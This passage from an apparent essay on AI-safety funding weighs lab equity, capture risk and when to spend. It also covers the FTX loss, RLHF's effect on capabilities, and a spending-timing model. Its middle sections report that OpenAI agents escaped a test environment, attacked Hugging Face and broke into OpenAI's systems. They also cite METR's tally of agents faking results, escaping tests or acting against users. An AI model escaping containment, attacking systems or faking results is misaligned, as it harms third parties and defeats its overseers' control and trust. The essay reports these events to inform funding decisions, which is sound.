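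Anthropic made the fund a limited liability company that it wholly owns, rather than a charity, so that it can switch between forms of giving, such as donating to nonprofits or paying particular groups of people directly. A charity's directors must serve its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't, whereas the managers of a wholly owned company answer to its owner. Anthropic has voluntarily ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

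When Anthropic announced the fund in October, it had not yet decided who would run it or who would benefit, as ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reported. It promised to give details in the following months. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused the company of courting public favour while "still holding control". Phil Buchanan, who leads a centre that studies effective philanthropy, was more hopeful but wanted to see what the fund would do.

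Shareholders could also exert pressure. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that Anthropic's charitable plans appeared as a cost in the figures it gave prospective investors. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good in one way or another. Investors accepted this when they bought in, but they may be less willing to accept it after a few bad years.

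The fund is not committed to paying for any safety work, so counting its $75 billion as money saved for AI safety would be a mistake. Anthropic's main example of what the fund might do is help workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

### The OpenAI Foundation's shares

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that legally controls the company, but in practice its position is similar to that of a charity that the company controls, because most of its directors have also sat on the company's board and nearly all its wealth is in the company's shares. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. It began that year with about $14 million on hand.

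The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from early December 2026, reports that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it.

Even the full $1 billion is 0.6% of what the Foundation owned at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. It had good reasons to start slowly, since it had little cash and few staff, but those reasons will weaken as it hires and finds it easier to sell shares. A foundation that could sell but chose to keep nearly everything in OpenAI would be making its charitable work depend on the success of frontier development.

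### Is lab equity already partly captured?

Some critics think that money held in lab equity has already been partly captured. Its value depends on the labs' success, so its owners may avoid paying for anything that would slow the labs down. A law that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would reduce the co-founders' pledge by about $11 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has ever given away. Even a co-founder who planned to keep none of the money might oppose the law because of the good that $11 billion could do.

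The incentive is much weaker for a typical employee. Suppose a grant to a campaign group raised the chance of that law by one in ten thousand. On average, this would cost an employee with $10 million in pledged shares about $100, far less than the grant. It would cost the co-founders' pledge about $1.1 million, possibly more than the grant. The financial incentive is therefore trivial for most staff, who are influenced more by loyalty to colleagues, pride in the company and the wish to believe that their work is good for the world.

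These influences could spread beyond the owners. A grantmaker with clients at Anthropic might stop recommending groups that want to pause AI, even to its other clients. A charity hoping for a large gift might soften its criticism without being asked. The public might also dismiss safety groups as an arm of Anthropic's shareholders, even if the groups were independent. Political work to slow AI down would be the most likely to suffer, while technical research, which AI companies tend to welcome, would probably do well.

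None of this is capture in the strict sense, because a dollar that goes to interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) instead of a campaign for a pause still funds safety work. But the money does less good than it would without restrictions, and how much less depends on what the donor thinks AI safety needs. A donor who expects technical research to solve most of the problem should hardly mind, while one who thinks the world needs a long pause may consider $112 billion of lab equity almost useless for that purpose, and may worry that it will drown out the groups they support.

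There isn't much evidence yet on how donors whose wealth comes from the AI labs behave, because most haven't been able to sell their shares. Coefficient Giving is an encouraging case. It funds Redwood Research, whose chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers investigating a serious incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. But TNW notes that Coefficient Giving's money came overwhelmingly from Facebook shares, so its example shows little about donors with lab wealth. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has insisted that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

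Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. This removes the suspicion that they shape their grants to make themselves richer, but a conflict of interest remains because the nonprofit will have more to give if Anthropic does well.

People inside the companies can take precautions of their own. One Anthropic employee wrote down, before joining, what would make them quit, and resolved not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. A donor could similarly decide, before they can sell their shares, what fraction will go to groups whose work might lower the share price. Safety groups could publish how much of their income comes from people who work at AI companies or hold large stakes in them. This would help outsiders look for bias, though it wouldn't prevent it.

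### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round, describes his policy as roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He gives three reasons. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his investments don't much affect how fast AI advances. Second, his giving rises and falls with his wealth. Third, the world needs his giving more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

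The third reason is an example of mission hedging, which means holding investments that pay off when the problem gets worse. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. AI shares triple in value in the fast case and halve in the slow one, while a broad mix of shares grows by 75% either way, so both have the same average return. If a dollar spent on safety does two units of good in the fast case and one in the slow case, a dollar invested in AI shares does 3.25 units of good on average, and a dollar in the broad mix does about 2.63. AI shares do 24% more good because they return more when money is most useful.

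The argument depends on money being more useful in the fast case. It might not be, because there would be less time to train researchers or pass laws, and many other safety donors would have become rich from the same shares. If a safety dollar did only half a unit of good in the fast case, AI shares would do 1 unit of good on average and the broad mix 1.31. With equal average returns, AI shares are better only if a dollar does more good when AI advances fast than when it advances slowly.

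A dollar doesn't necessarily do more good when the need is greater. A city needs firefighters most during a fire, but it has to hire and train them beforehand. Fast AI progress probably makes money more useful for emergency work, such as investigating an accident, but not for training researchers or building relationships with lawmakers. A funder could therefore keep AI shares to pay for emergency work and spend early on training and relationships.

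Tallinn's first reason has become stronger, because someone who buys AI shares on the stock market today gives the company no cash and little endorsement. He thinks that even in 2021 Anthropic's founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but that they preferred investors who cared less about profit. He concedes that such investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

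Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought would increase the danger, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said. Tallinn accepts that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it, but he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused.

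Tallinn and Dai could each be right about his own case. Tallinn has a long record of funding safety work, so his wealth is likely to go there, and the extra money may justify some bias. Dai's influence comes mostly from his writing, where bias would do more damage than a larger donation could offset. Holding AI shares is riskiest for someone with neither a record of giving nor a plan to give soon, because only their good intentions suggest that the money will go to AI safety.

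### Reasons to sell early

A donor can sell their lab equity and invest the proceeds elsewhere until they are ready to give. This ends most of the conflict of interest without forcing them to spend the money straight away. A donor who still wants to bet on AI can hold shares in chipmakers and several AI companies. They would gain from the industry's growth but have no particular reason to protect one lab.

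Safety donors as a group may own too many AI shares. Apart from Moskovitz, most of the field's wealthy supporters hold much of their money in Anthropic and other AI companies. Each might reasonably want some AI shares, but their combined holdings leave the field's funding exposed to a few companies' share prices. A donor can help correct this by diversifying, even if their own portfolio looks sensible by itself.

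The loss from switching from lab equity to other AI shares is also hard to estimate. In 2025 one investor calculated that Nvidia shares bought partly with borrowed money in January 2021 had grown about fortyfold, and doubted that lab equity had done much better. The investor admitted that Nvidia was a favorable example. Someone who borrows to buy shares could lose everything if the shares crash.

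Anthropic matches gifts of shares, so an employee who sells first and donates the cash may lose the match. The employee could instead give the shares to a donor-advised fund and ask it to sell them at once, which in the United States usually avoids capital gains tax as well. If the match is one-for-one, an employee who keeps the shares and gives them later without a match would need them to double in value to donate as much, even ignoring tax.

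A fall in AI shares would affect independent scrutiny of AI as well as donors' plans. TNW cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff have about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. At a payout rate of 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually, but $18.5 billion less if AI shares halved. Only part of the lost money would have gone to safety, but groups that audit AI companies would be among those competing for the remaining funds.

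TNW argues that auditing would be more necessary after a crash. Tallinn's reasoning suggests the opposite, since AI shares should be low when AI is advancing slowly. Which is right depends on the cause of the crash. If AI stops improving, the danger grows more slowly and a smaller safety budget may be enough. If borrowing becomes expensive while the models keep improving, companies may cut corners on safety just as their auditors run short of money. A serious accident would be worse, because it could lower share prices and increase the need for scrutiny at the same time. A crash caused by high borrowing costs is easy to imagine, since Pollard mentions them among the worries around the time of Anthropic's listing.

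A donor can protect auditors without giving up all its AI shares. Suppose a donor has $30 million and has promised an auditor $10 million a year. If all of it is in AI shares and the shares lose half their value, the money will last 18 months instead of three years. If $20 million is in short-term government bonds, the same fall leaves enough for two and a half years. Money already promised to a group that must keep working through a crash should be in safe assets, and AI shares are better suited to money that nobody depends on yet.

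### What FTX lost

FTX chose its AI investment very well, but AI safety got nothing from it. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, started in early 2022 and made AI safety one of its main causes. FTX collapsed that November, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. The fund's staff resigned after the collapse and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Some people who had left their jobs to start safety groups, because so much money seemed to be available, then had to compete for much less.

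FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, when Anthropic was worth around $18 billion. At its 2026 listing, the company was worth about 80 times as much. Even after dilution from new shares, the stake would probably have been worth tens of billions of dollars. If the holder had been honest and had kept his promises, that money could have paid for AI safety work on a larger scale than ever before.

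But FTX's collapse was a loss rather than capture. The money from selling its Anthropic stake went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic, so the sale didn't directly speed up frontier development. If FTX's money ever did, it was in 2022, when FTX bought the stake and Anthropic received $500 million. Safety donors who say that the stake went to capabilities work are confusing the purchase with the sale.

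The distinction changes the saving rule from the earlier calculation. A funder should count the yearly chance of collapse once, because it only destroys the good that the money would have done. The chance of capture needs multiplying by 1 + h, to include the harm:

keep saving while r + g is greater than the chance of collapse + λ(1 + h)

With r + g at 7% and h at 0.5, a funder whose only risk is a 5% yearly chance of collapse should keep saving. If the only risk is a 5% yearly chance of capture, the funder should spend, because the expected loss is 7.5% a year. The expected loss is also 7.5% if collapse and capture each have a 3% yearly chance, so the funder should spend even though neither risk alone would justify it.

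Collapse and capture also call for different protections. A donor can guard against collapse by moving the money out of their own business and into a separate charity that holds several kinds of assets. If Bankman-Fried had done this with honestly earned money, much of it would have survived FTX's failure. But a separate charity with a varied portfolio can still change its position on frontier development. A written purpose, an end date and trustees who own no AI shares help more against capture, though they wouldn't protect the money if the charity had invested it all in one company that failed.

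After FTX collapsed, even money that grantees had already received wasn't entirely safe. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, had received about $27 million from FTX in 2022 and agreed to return all of it to the bankruptcy managers. A grantee with a long runway from a single donor should therefore ask where the donor's money came from.

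## Does early spending on safety-only institutions lower the risk or move it?

The simplest argument for spending early is that nobody can redirect money a safety group has already spent on research. If a fund is empty by 2028, its trustees will have no money to give an AI company in 2029, however much their views have changed. This argument is correct about the money itself.

The skills and methods that early spending pays for can still serve capabilities work, and so can a safety group's good name if an AI company mentions the group in its publicity. Early spending therefore replaces one risk with another, which may be smaller or larger depending on what the money buys.

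Making a grant doesn't immediately end the risk that money will be captured before it is spent. Suppose the funder and the grantee each have a 3% chance of capture per year. A dollar that the funder holds for five years has a 14% chance of capture. If the grantee instead receives five years' budget at once and spends it evenly, the average dollar still has a 7% chance, because it remains unspent for two and a half years. The risk ends only when the work is done, and a research group can't do five years of good work in one year.

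### What makes an institution safety-only?

An institution's mission statement is poor evidence that it works only on safety, as OpenAI's history shows. Who benefits from its output is better evidence. METR tests AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them, and it publishes its findings for governments and the public as well as for companies. But a company that learns from an outside tester where its agents fail also learns what to improve, so few institutions are safety-only in the strictest sense.

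A group that depends on AI companies' money will find it hard to criticise them. METR takes no funding from AI companies and turns down donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. As its founder Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR was once open to gifts from individual employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR will forgo more money under its current, stricter rule as Anthropic's staff become free to give away their shares.

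METR still depends on the companies for access to their models and a large amount of free use, which it needs for its research. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicts of interest. A funder could reduce the problem by paying for the use, but a grant can't make a company open its unreleased models to outsiders.

The hardest thing to judge is where an institution's staff will go next. If most of them later work for governments, universities or other safety groups, their training stays in the field. If many go on to build models, the institution has partly trained staff for AI companies for free. At the 2.3% yearly crossover rate that the fellowship data suggested, about 11% of a group's staff would leave for other work at frontier companies within five years. Those people would have done safety work first, so this doesn't mean that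 11% of the grant was lost. At almost no cost, a funder could ask every applicant where the people who left in the past five years now work.

### How outside institutions could make capture less likely

An institution can change what others regard as normal. METR prototyped a policy in which developers commit to stronger safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, early in 2026, of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which, as competitors, they would probably not have shown one another. But companies can weaken a policy as easily as they adopt it, and critics say Anthropic has already weakened its own.

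Safety-only institutions also offer careers outside the AI companies. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies, and that fundraising limits how many it can recruit. According to TNW, Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger pointed out that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. People holding safety funds also benefit if they can get advice from experts whose income doesn't depend on AI shares.

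The best example of what such groups can do is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's accident in July 2026, when escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

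METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work (METR, 2026). Philanthropic funders had already paid for the expertise. Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood its $36 million grant in November 2025, eight months before anyone knew there would be an incident to investigate. A funder who had waited for the incident could not have assembled such a team in time.

The investigation revealed that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, rather than one or two as the public had believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it also used the outsiders' findings in its own analysis.

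However, the investigators from Redwood and METR worked within narrow limits. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how the company investigated the incident and planned to prevent another. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice because the data had been inadequate. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought the method would fail completely against a more dangerous AI. OpenAI could still tell the public that it had let outsiders in, and so gained some credibility from Redwood's and METR's reputations.

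METR wants to make the arrangement less dependent on a company's goodwill. It has recorded 44 cases of agents from large AI companies faking results, escaping from tests or doing things their users did not want. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and study their training data.

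None of this work examined donors or foundations, so it is only indirect evidence about capture. It may make some holders of safety money less willing to believe that frontier developers can be trusted. A reassuring investigation could have the opposite effect, which would be justified if it were accurate. A watchdog could address capture directly by publishing how much each large holder had promised to safety work, granted and still held, and by asking for an explanation when those amounts stopped matching.

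### What a small reduction in the hazard is worth

Suppose a funder spends $10 million on such a watchdog, and people have saved $10 billion for safety work. The watchdog lowers the capture hazard on those savings by 0.1 percentage points a year, perhaps from 3% to 2.9%, for five years. Ignoring investment growth and the slow shrinkage of the savings, the money it preserves is:

$10 billion × 0.1% × 5 = $50 million

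That is five times the cost of the grant. If the harm ratio is 0.5, the watchdog also prevents harm equal to the good that another $25 million in safety spending would do. Without counting that harm, a reduction of 0.02 percentage points a year would cover the cost. Speed also matters, because each year without the watchdog exposes another $10 million to capture, as much as the grant itself.

This calculation is the strongest reason to think that early spending can lower the risk for everyone, but nobody could tell whether the watchdog had worked. If 100 equal funds held the $10 billion, a reduction of 0.1 points would prevent, on average, half of one capture in five years. The watchdog's staff could spend their whole careers believing they had succeeded, without any evidence either way. They could also make matters slightly worse, for example by endorsing careless holders. A 0.1-point increase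 would cost the same $50 million and would be just as hard to detect.

Most of the benefit also goes to other funders' savings. A funder with $100 million who pays for the watchdog preserves about $500,000 of its own money, a twentieth of the cost. It should still pay if it cares about safety work regardless of who funds it, but each funder may hope another will pay. Coefficient Giving, which supports much of the field, has more reason than most to go first.

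### Safety research that became a product

Early spending could also increase the danger if the work it funds makes AI more useful or easier to build. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade. His account includes his own mistakes.

Much of the argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from an AI model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training then rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. This lets people teach an AI something they can recognise but can't easily write down as a rule, such as what makes an answer considerate. Alignment researchers wanted the method for that reason, and it turned out to be just as valuable for making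 chatbots that people enjoy using.

OpenAI's researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviours in simulated environments, then applied it to language models. This led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions much better. Dario Amodei pushed to make the language models larger. He argued, among other things, that alignment researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values meaningfully. As Ngo understands it, Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, opposed this push internally, while his colleague Geoffrey Irving supported it.

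In 2021 OpenAI was also working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. The justification was that being able to look things up would make a model more honest, and several researchers joined the project because they cared about alignment. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and techniques from InstructGPT, and someone who had been close to the work described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

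Researchers then took these ideas to other companies. Irving went to DeepMind, where he helped start work on its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020. He later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that DeepMind presented as alignment research. Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Anthropic's first paper described the company's assistant, a predecessor of Claude, as a laboratory for alignment.

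These researchers worked for AI companies, so their history is a stronger warning against funding safety work inside those companies than against funding METR. But independence would not have stopped safety research from contributing to capabilities work. If a university group had invented RLHF with a donor's money and published it, every developer could have used it for free.

Some outside groups did hold back work that might advance capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made its research private by default because it was worried about helping capabilities. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gave another example in a comment on Ngo's post. In early 2023, Kulveit's group discussed how language models could do better with somewhere to write down intermediate steps, and with better software around them for acting as agents. The group saw these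 as easy ways to advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and worked on other things.

Kulveit thinks that publishing would have made the group larger and its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and finding money, though its funding has grown since the start of 2026. Donors tend to reward results they can see, and they can't see work that a group decides not to publish. A funder that chooses grantees by their most impressive results may therefore end up supporting those whose work contributes most to capabilities.

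### How much did human feedback speed up AI?

Christiano (2023) still stands behind his work on RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explained that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what would go wrong once people did. Building the simple version showed that it was practical, and more ambitious methods for supervising AI needed the same technical ingredients. He also thought it unwise to slow AI by refusing to make it do what people want, which he compared with opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and become less popular.

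As for the harm, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He also expected that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have affected the public much as ChatGPT did.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where Christiano posted this, was baffled by that claim so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. He also doubted that other companies would soon have developed RLHF themselves. As they discussed it, the two found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka was counting all AI investment, $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano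 was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised that total by 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later.

Ngo sides with Habryka and cites OpenAI's results for InstructGPT. Human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. If RLHF could make up for a hundredfold difference in size, it was more than a minor convenience. Ngo also points to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which was not trained with RLHF and often gave unhinged answers.

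The InstructGPT result does not settle whether Christiano was right that imitation would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. The fair comparison is with a large model trained to imitate good answers. Ngo takes the 175-billion-parameter model to be one, but OpenAI describes it only as a GPT-3 model. If it had no such training, the result shows only that RLHF is much better than nothing, which Christiano never denied. Beth Barnes also objected that the smaller model had probably learned to please those particular raters. Christiano had seen direct comparisons between an imitation-trained version of GPT-3.5 and one trained with RLHF, in which RLHF gave a real but modest improvement. Those two versions may have differed in other ways.

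The claim that others would have done the work anyway is also weaker if those others cared about safety. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that the work was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Ngo makes the same point about the whole field, since many of the people who might have done the work first were also alignment researchers. Even if one researcher holding back would have changed little, all of them doing so could have caused a real delay. A large funder that supports many of these people should therefore consider their combined effect.

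Even Christiano's low estimate, three lost days, amounts to a $600 million loss for a funder who would pay $200 million to delay dangerous AI by a day. That is far more than a small research team costs. Christiano would answer that time was worth less in 2018, when so few people were working on AI risk that an extra week would have achieved little. But a successful method can do harm far out of proportion to its funding, unlike captured cash, which can do only as much harm as what it buys.

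Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that develops ways for people to supervise capable AI systems, accepts that much alignment research has made AI more profitable. He wanted Ngo to weigh the benefits more carefully, since AI could be in a worse state. Current models mostly don't cause havoc, for example, and they write out much of their reasoning where people can check it. Ngo isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. His main complaint is that people who set out to advance alignment found excuses for advancing capabilities instead, and that their community didn't challenge them.

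Ngo calls this pattern "pessimization", meaning that people bring about the opposite of what they intended. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that ordinary causes of failure explain most such cases. For a funder, it matters more whether anyone could have foreseen the problem. When a commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most severe critics, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF when it appeared, Ngo said this moved him slightly towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet at the time. A grantmaker probably wouldn't have objected to it then either.

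### Adding leakage to the saving rule

The saving rule can also include ℓ, the leakage share. The leaked part of a safety grant does no good for safety and does h units of harm per dollar. A dollar spent now is therefore worth:

1 − ℓ(1 + h)

With h at 0.5, a dollar is worth 0.78 if 15% of it leaks and 0.93 if 5% does.

Saved money can also leak when someone eventually spends it. In the earlier five-year example, with r + g at 7% and a capture hazard of 3%, a saved dollar was worth 1.22, minus 0.08 for the harm that captured money does. If 15% of the later grant leaks, the 1.22 falls to 0.95, and subtracting the same 0.08 leaves 0.86.

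| Share that leaks | Dollar spent now | Dollar saved for five years, then spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| 15% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Saving is better in every row of the table, where early and late grants leak equally. But if early grants leak 5% and later ones 15%, spending now is worth 0.93 and saving 0.86, so the funder should spend. With later leakage at 15%, spending is better whenever early leakage is below about 9%. If the funder gives a group five years of runway by paying its budget in advance, however, the 7% chance of capture calculated earlier raises a 5% leakage share to about 12%. Saving is then better again, provided the 15% already includes the later grant's runway.

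Whether to spend now or later depends almost entirely on the difference in exposure to capture between saved and spent money. Leakage that would happen whenever the money was spent is a reason to choose better grants, but it has little bearing on when to make them. If an outside tester would leak 5% of its funding to capabilities work in either 2026 or 2031, a funder should consider it a good grant at both dates.

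The formula treats the leaked part as lost to safety, which is right for a researcher who leaves but wrong for a published method that both sides can use. For a method, the funder should subtract only ℓh. At 15% leakage and h of 0.5, this makes the dollar worth 0.93 instead of 0.78.

The other adjustment is that the harm ratio, h, may be far higher for an idea than for cash, as the RLHF estimates suggest. If 5% of a grant goes into a method that does 20 times as much harm per dollar as safety work does good, the harm exactly cancels the good done by the whole grant, even if safety researchers can also use the method. Most grants produce no such method, so the average value of a grant depends heavily on the few that do. People who trust the leading AI companies would put h below zero and count the same leakage as a benefit.

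### Will early grants leak less than later ones?

Leakage may well rise. AI companies are increasingly using AI to do alignment research, and Ngo points out that a model good at alignment research is likely to be good at capabilities research too. Such models could also turn a published safety idea into a working product faster than people can. Marks says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work makes models more commercially valuable. That suggests safety work and profitable work already overlap a lot at Anthropic.

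But the worst leakage so far happened early. When few people had tried RLHF, a small team could do a lot for the whole industry. The same team would probably make less difference to capabilities today, when the large companies employ many people to find such improvements. People also have more years to find a profitable use for an early result. Early grants therefore don't necessarily leak less than later ones.

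The kind of work donors fund probably matters more than the year they fund it. It helps to ask whether an AI company would pay for the work if no donor did. Companies will usually pay to fix faults that annoy customers, so a donor who funds such repairs may only speed up the next product. One commenter on Ngo's post argued that safety work with commercial value is probably worse than useless unless there is a specific reason to do it early. Another replied that early work could still matter, because a problem can become obvious enough for a company to fix long before it alarms governments enough to slow AI down.

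By this standard, accident investigations and tests for dangerous behaviour seem to leak relatively little into capabilities work, especially if the testers' income doesn't come from AI companies. The same seems true of work on laws that require companies to report accidents, and on tracking where safety money goes. These institutions also need years to gain skill and trust, which is a separate reason to fund them early. Marks recommends METR and Redwood over trying to speed up a favoured AI company, though he also recommends the companies' safety teams.

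Research that makes assistants more helpful seems likely to contribute much more to capabilities. Ngo also worries about methods for judging an AI's work on tasks with no easily checked answer, because the same methods could produce valuable training data. Fellowships fall in between, since a fellow may spend a career on safety or take the training to an AI company. Their funders can lower the risk by making sure good safety jobs exist for people who finish.

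If a project might produce a powerful method, the funder and the researchers can agree in advance who will see the results and who will decide whether to publish. But Marks argues that secrecy holds back science. Secrecy can also hide capture, because when a group keeps most of its work private, its donors will find it harder to notice that the work is no longer about safety.

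## How much does capture weigh against the other reasons to spend or wait?

Even if nobody captures the savings, they may do nothing for safety, because powerful AI may arrive before anyone spends them. Richer donors may also fund the best projects first. But a funder who waits can learn which work helps, and avoids giving groups more money than they can use. Any of these reasons could settle the decision, whatever the risk of capture.

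### A model of when to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the fullest attempt to work out when to spend AI-safety money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Cook and Corlouer imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research includes knowledge, trained people and safe AI models. Influence means control over how others build AI, whether through contacts at a company or through laws.

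Both are stocks that spending builds up and time wears down. If prices stay the same, influence, I, changes each year by:

x^0.2 − 0.25 × I

Doubling yearly spending on influence buys only about 15% more new influence. Existing influence halves in about 2.8 years, because the companies a funder knows may fall behind new ones. Cook guessed that research loses only 3% of its value a year, a half-life of about 23 years.

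The chance that AGI goes well rises with both stocks along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little when the world is far from ready or almost fully ready, and helps most in between. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the best plan is the one with the highest average chance of success across the possible dates. Success counts for 2% less for each year it comes later (plausible range 0.5% to 5%), mainly because another catastrophe could make the work useless.

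The best share of capital to spend each year between 2022 and 2030 ran from about 5% to 35%:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI likely by 2030 | AGI likely by 2040 | AGI likely by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The date matters most when the problem is hard. A funder with decades left can save enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but one with only eight years doesn't have time to. Funders in 2022 were spending at most 3% a year, less than the lowest figure in the table. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year.

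The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". Several are now out of date. Cook set the funding pool at $4 billion, a share of a combined fortune that was more than half Sam Bankman-Fried's, and his company collapsed a few weeks after the model came out. The funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026 alone, though the list counts some money twice. If a tenth of the $370 billion in expected AI philanthropy goes to safety, the future pool is $37 billion and these funders are spending about 5% of it a year, near the bottom of the model's range.

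The model also has no term for capture. Raising its discount rate would be a poor substitute, because capture threatens only unspent money, while a higher discount rate lowers the value of all later success, including success from work already funded. A better version would give the fund a yearly chance of disappearing and let captured money bring AGI closer. The second change would mean rebuilding much of the model, because Cook and Corlouer's AGI arrival dates don't depend on what anyone spends.

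Even so, capture would probably change the best spending share less than the timeline does. In the simpler Ramsey rule, a 2% chance of total loss raises that share by one to four percentage points. In the medium-difficulty row of the table, moving AGI from 2040 to 2030 raises it by 18 points.

If influence has the guessed half-life of 2.8 years, it shrinks by about 22% a year, far more than a fund loses to a 2% capture hazard. Open Philanthropy's influence at OpenAI had largely gone within seven years of the grant, which fits the guess fairly well. A funder who hurries to buy influence just to escape capture may therefore lose more than one who waits.

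### Adding a deadline to the saving rule

The saving rule needs one more term, p, which is the chance per year that the time for useful safety spending ends. That could happen because AI has become too powerful to control, or because somebody has already made it safe. The rule becomes:

keep saving while r + g is greater than p + λ(1 + h)

Like the chance of collapse, p counts only once, because money that arrives too late does no harm. A funder who has included AI's arrival in the discount rate, ρ, shouldn't add it again here.

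Suppose r + g is 7%, the capture hazard is 2% and the harm ratio is 0.5, so that capture costs 3% a year. If p is 5%, the total cost of waiting is 8% a year, which is more than r + g, so the funder should spend. Without capture, the cost would be only 5%, and the funder should save. If p is 10%, the funder should spend even if there is no risk of capture. The table shows the value of a dollar saved for five years, where a dollar spent today is worth 1.00.

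| Chance per year that useful spending ends (p) | Saved dollar, no capture | Saved dollar, with capture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| 5% | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Capture changes the decision only when p, the yearly chance that time runs out, is between 4% and 7%, or about 33% to 50% over ten years. A funder who thinks the ten-year chance is above 50% should spend now without first settling the argument about capture, while one who thinks it is below 33% should save despite the risk.

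The range depends on the expected return. If r + g is 20%, perhaps because the savings are in AI shares, capture changes the choice between spending and waiting when p is between 17% and 20%.

### How soon might powerful AI arrive?

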